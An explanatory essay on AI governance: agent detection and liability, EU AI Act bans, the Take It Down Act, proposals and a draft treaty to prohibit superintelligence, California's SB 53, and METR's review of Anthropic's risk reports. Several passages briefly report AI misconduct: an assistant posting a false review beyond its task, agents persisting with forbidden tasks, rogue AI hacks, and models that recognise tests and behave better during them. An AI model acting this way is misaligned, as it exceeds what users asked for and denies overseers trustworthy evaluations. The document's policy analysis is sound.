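Guessing which visitors are AI agents is likely to hurt people who use a computer in unusual ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 of a shop's 100,000 human visitors use assistive software, and that its check for agents wrongly blocks 10% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. The check would block 200 people who use assistive software and 98 who don't, so 2% of the visitors would make up about two thirds of the people wrongly blocked.

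Some disabled people may also want to use an agent, for example because they can't easily fill in a long form with a keyboard. An exemption would help them, but the site would have to take their word or ask for proof. New York's schools can exempt eye-tracking software fairly easily because they know their students, but a shop that asked for proof would be collecting medical information from strangers.

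A site could instead make every visitor prove that they are a person, perhaps with an identity document. That would end anonymous browsing and the pseudonyms that some open source contributors prefer, and a small project would have to protect the documents it collected. The check also wouldn't enforce a ban on agents, because a person could pass it and then hand the account to an agent. But it could limit each person to one account, so that a blocked operator couldn't open another.

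Agents are easier to identify when a site is willing to admit them. An operator could sign its agent's requests with a cryptographic key, and the site could check the signature against a register of operators. Honest operators would have a reason to sign if signing got their agents in. Signatures wouldn't reveal hidden agents, since an unsigned visitor could be a person. Signing therefore suits a conduct rule better than a ban, and people who use no agent wouldn't have to prove anything.

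### Finding someone to hold responsible

A conduct rule for AI agents needs a person or company to be responsible when an agent breaks it. Some open source projects make sure someone is responsible by refusing fully autonomous agents or by requiring somebody to vouch for a newcomer.

Choosing who is responsible is harder when several parties are involved. For example, a shopper may give a task to an assistant that one company runs and another trained. The Ninth Circuit named the user, but only as the person who accesses the site. It would make sense for users to be responsible for what they request, and for the company running the assistant to be responsible for anything it does beyond that. If someone asks for a pair of shoes and the assistant also posts a false review, the user could hardly have prevented it. The company knows more about how its assistant behaves and is better able to pay,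 which are two of the considerations Shavell uses to decide when liability works.

Anonymity weakens deterrence, and a larger fine may not make up for it. In the deterrence formula, the chance of catching an AI agent's operator depends on whether a site notices the breach and whether it can trace the operator. If the site notices half of all breaches and can trace the operator in a quarter of those, the operator is fined for one breach in eight, so the fine has to be at least eight times the gain. If the site can never trace the operator, no fine is large enough.

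A deposit would let a project penalize an operator it cannot identify. For example, an operator could be required to pay $20 before submitting anything and get it back after making a reasonable contribution. Otherwise, the project could keep the money. Like the reporting fee that Stenberg rejected for curl, even a refundable deposit would deter some people with good work to offer. The sum would also be trivial to a company running thousands of agents.

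Records help settle what happened. A log of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any human approvals would show whether the operator of the matplotlib agent asked for the attack. But the log of a shopping assistant like Perplexity's could include screenshots of someone's orders and addresses. Letting the operator keep the log and open it only in a dispute would better protect privacy, but the other side would have to trust the operator not to edit it. An independent auditor, of the kind Stosz wants for AI companies, could check that operators keep honest logs without making the logs public.

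A penalty for an AI agent's conduct has to reach its operator, and blocking one account rarely does. The company that supplies the model may be able to do more, because it usually knows who pays for the service and can cut them off everywhere. That would give AI companies a lot of power over their customers, so they would need a way to hear appeals. Cutting off access wouldn't work on an operator who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on their own machine, since that operator has no account to lose.

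## Laws on prohibited uses and proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Legislators can regulate the companies that build and sell AI as well as the people who use it. They can therefore impose some bans that are easier to enforce than those of schools and courts, because a government can inspect a product on sale or a data center, while a school can't inspect every student's phone.

### Banned practices in the EU AI Act

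Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans a list of practices but leaves the technology behind them legal. Since February 2025, it has forbidden employers and schools to use AI to infer the emotions of workers or students, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre can't use software to analyse its employees' voices for signs of frustration, but Article 5 doesn't stop it from using the same software on customers, who, unlike most employees, can refuse by hanging up.

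Article 5 also bans social scoring, in which an AI system rates people over time by their behaviour or personality and the score leads to unfair treatment. Treatment is unfair if it is out of proportion to the behaviour or happens in an unrelated setting. A bank may still use a customer's repayment record to decide on a loan. A council would probably break the rule if it had AI score people's social media posts to decide who gets housing help.

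The emotion rule bans a technology, but only in two settings. Within them it also forbids harmless uses, such as an app that tells a lecturer when students look confused. The social scoring rule is closer to a conduct rule, because it applies only if the score leads to unfair treatment. Both rules cover only AI, so a manager who judges moods by watching faces breaks neither. That gap seems tolerable, since a manager can't watch hundreds of workers all day the way software can.

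A company that breaks Article 5 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. If monitoring its staff's emotions saved that company €7 million, a 1% chance of the maximum fine would offset the saving, though regulators may well impose a smaller fine.

### The 2026 ban on nudification tools

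In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers had wanted the ban since a scandal in late 2025 over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The European Commission's original proposal didn't include it, but national governments added it in March, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban has applied since 2 December.

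The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes a provisional text that would prohibit companies from selling AI systems made for nudification, or any AI system without reasonable safety measures to prevent nudified images. The ban would also apply to those who deploy the systems.

The ban on purpose-built tools affects almost no harmless products, because a program for undressing people without their consent has no legitimate use. The requirement for safety measures covers ordinary image generators and works more like a conduct rule for developers, who may sell the product if they take precautions. Regulators can check much of their compliance by testing whether a generator refuses such requests. But "reasonable" is a vague standard, and regulators will have to decide what precautions are reasonable for open-weight models, since developers can't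 stop users from removing the safeguards.

The amendment that added this ban also postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, as the law firm Cooley notes. The detailed technical standards for those duties weren't ready. Legislators can draft a ban on a few products much faster than they can write testing rules for thousands of companies.

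### Punishing publication in the United States

The US Take It Down Act deals with the same harm by punishing publication. It became law on 19 May 2025 and makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of someone without their consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). The criminal offence applies whether the publisher used AI, ordinary editing software or a camera. It doesn't cover someone who makes such an image without publishing it, or someone who writes the software.

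The Act also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request, or face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the rule in May 2026.

WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) reports that by June the Department of Justice had announced a first conviction and a new criminal case, and obtained a warrant to seize two web domains that published forged images. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* reports that the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. The Act doesn't forbid the tools, so the letters presumably relied on the platform rule. These few actions show that prosecutors can use the law, but they don't show whether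 fewer people now publish such images.

Publication is fairly easy to detect, because the image is public and the victim has a strong reason to complain. The publisher may be anonymous, but a platform can remove the image without knowing who posted it. Removal can't fully undo the harm, because strangers may have saved copies, and that is a good reason to restrict the tools as well, as the EU does, even though the restriction won't affect people who have already downloaded a model.

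The platform rule may also have a chilling effect, because a platform with 48 hours to decide on a doubtful request is safer removing the image. It risks a large penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Both laws assume that capable AI models exist. In an October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks.

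The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It sets two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong public support. It doesn't say who would judge whether scientists agree or how to measure public support.

More than 700 people had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence by its launch day, 22 October, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter later counted over 50,000. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The list shows that support crosses party lines,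 but it is weaker evidence about the risk itself because most of the famous signatories have no expertise in AI.

The conditions for lifting the proposed ban on superintelligence put the burden of proof on AI developers. QEMU's developers relaxed their ban on AI-generated code because the tools had improved and the legal risk had become clearer. But more capable AI would make the signatories of the superintelligence proposal more worried, so only better evidence of safety could end that ban.

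### How a draft treaty would enforce the ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, has drafted an agreement to enforce such a ban. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full proposal.

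The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern the agreement through an executive council. Nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, so the draft regulates how much computing a run uses, measured in FLOP (the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform).

The last column of the table below shows how long 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, would take to reach each threshold at full speed. Sixteen is the most anyone could keep outside a monitored site, and that many cost about $500,000 in 2025. The calculation assumes, based on a forum discussion of MIRI's thresholds, that one H100 takes about 27 hours to perform 10²⁰ FLOP.

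| Computing used in training | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |

The agreement's limits are low enough that it would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

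Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The coalition would also track every new chip from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, to check whether owners were training new models or only running old ones. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally action to disrupt their projects.

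Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several tests for this, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and strong controls on misuse. They think the halt could last decades.

### Why building is easier to police than using

Training a leading AI model is easier to detect than using a chatbot, which a lawyer can do at home without leaving a trace. Training requires thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers and use enough electricity to be noticeable. Few organisations can afford this, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research. A ban on use would have to cover anyone with a phone, as well as AI agents, which almost never abandoned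 a forbidden task in the tests on open source projects.

This advantage shrinks near the treaty's threshold. At the same conversion rate, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 12,500 H100s, which would cost around $390 million at 2025 prices. A 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 125, which would cost about $4 million and be far easier to hide. Real projects would need somewhat more chips because chips rarely run at full speed. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP is unlikely to produce superintelligence today, though, so the low threshold leaves a margin for error.

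A training ban also has to come before the dangerous model exists. Once somebody has trained it, anyone with a copy can run it on fewer chips than training required, and inspectors would have to control use as well. Scher and colleagues make the same point about AI that can substantially automate AI research. In 2025 they judged that their draft agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, the agreement may soon need stricter rules.

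### Objections to the ban

The hardest technical problem is that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability keeps falling, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and somebody could train it in a week on 16 unmonitored chips. A sudden improvement in training methods could bring that date forward.

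The proposal would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. This restriction would be harder to verify than a limit on computing, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. It would rely on interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and a list of approved training methods. Interviews will reveal less if AI systems do a growing share of the research. However, a treaty without the research restriction would not last, because the computing limit would stop working within a few years.

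Another danger is that a country could run a secret project. Scher and colleagues argue that the coalition must therefore find existing chips itself and not rely on owners to declare them, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. They also accept that a country could leave the agreement openly and move fast, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips would give other countries perhaps a decade to respond, but it would also end the use of today's AI. A ban in one country would achieve little by itself. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

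Critics can also object that "superintelligence" is too vague to prohibit. The computing threshold mostly avoids this problem, because a training run either exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP or doesn't. But computation is a proxy for danger, so the threshold would forbid some safe large models and miss a dangerous small one. The research rule is still vague. A method that lets a translation app run on a phone with less computation might also reduce the computation needed for training, so a cautious researcher might drop the project. The draft exempts application-specific AI such as self-driving cars, but Scher and colleagues admit that the restriction may have to be somewhat broad within AI research.

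Everyone would also lose the benefits of better AI, including life-saving medical advances. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies a halt, and they say many experts put the risk at around that level. Somebody who puts it at one in a million could reasonably reject a halt that might last decades. The disagreement is mainly about the probability, and better enforcement wouldn't settle it. Those who accept the 10% estimate have a strong case for acting in advance, because extinction is irreversible.

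A government that monitors chips and tracks researchers could abuse those powers. Supporters of a ban reply that superintelligence might give a few company executives far more power, and that shared international control and narrow legal authority would limit abuse. That is plausible for democracies, but such limits would do little to protect researchers in countries whose courts can't restrain the police.

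Scher and colleagues say there is not yet the political will for their agreement, so they propose to build up to it in stages. Some political will has appeared since. According to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, which is much less than a prohibition.

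### Duties on developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, lets companies continue to develop frontier models. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a safety plan, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the act with similar laws passed in New York and Illinois.

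The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show they meet the AI Act's duties. For the most capable models, signatories commit to writing a safety framework, testing for severe risks, bringing in outside evaluators in many cases, and reporting serious incidents. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose AI since August 2026.

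*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait, so SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. This is a good argument if the evidence arrives before the harm occurs.

Anyone can see whether a company has published a plan, but only the company knows whether it followed the plan or left an incident out. SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly, mostly requiring death, injury or catastrophic harm, with an exception for models that deceive their developers in seriously dangerous ways. This probably explains why the law didn't cover the hacks that Pho (2026) describes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, including one involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls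 that a mistake.

Employees could reveal what a company hides, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the law narrowed which employees it protects. The final law's main protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who came across a problem by chance might not qualify.

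The penalties are also light, at up to $1 million per violation. If skipping a safety test let a company release a model a week earlier and earn an extra $10 million, the penalty would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a much stronger deterrent.

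### Checking a developer's own claims

Even if a company does everything asked of it and honestly reports that the risk is low, outsiders need to know whether its methods would have revealed a high risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this question for Anthropic in October 2026.

Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

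An example with invented numbers shows why that doubt matters. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods give a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also give a "low" result 80% of the time when the risk is high, that result reduces the outsider's estimate only to about 8.6%. If they give a "low" result just 10% of the time when the risk is high, the estimate falls to about 1.2%.

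A model may recognise a test and behave better during it, which is one reason for doubt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its own limitations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on the tests. She thinks talk of auditing companies is premature until they make claims that somebody can check.

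The October 2025 statement would prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe, and a well-founded agreement would also require a reliable way to test for misalignment. The ban would give scientists more time to find one, while a conduct rule has to rely on whatever tests exist when the company releases its model.

Access is easier to improve than the tests. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, said the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR used extensive private data for its November assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic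 risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about that speed-up, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust only Anthropic's.

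Anthropic gives METR this access voluntarily. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. A company that disliked an assessor's findings could end the arrangement without breaking that law, but knowingly publishing false statements about catastrophic risk would break it.
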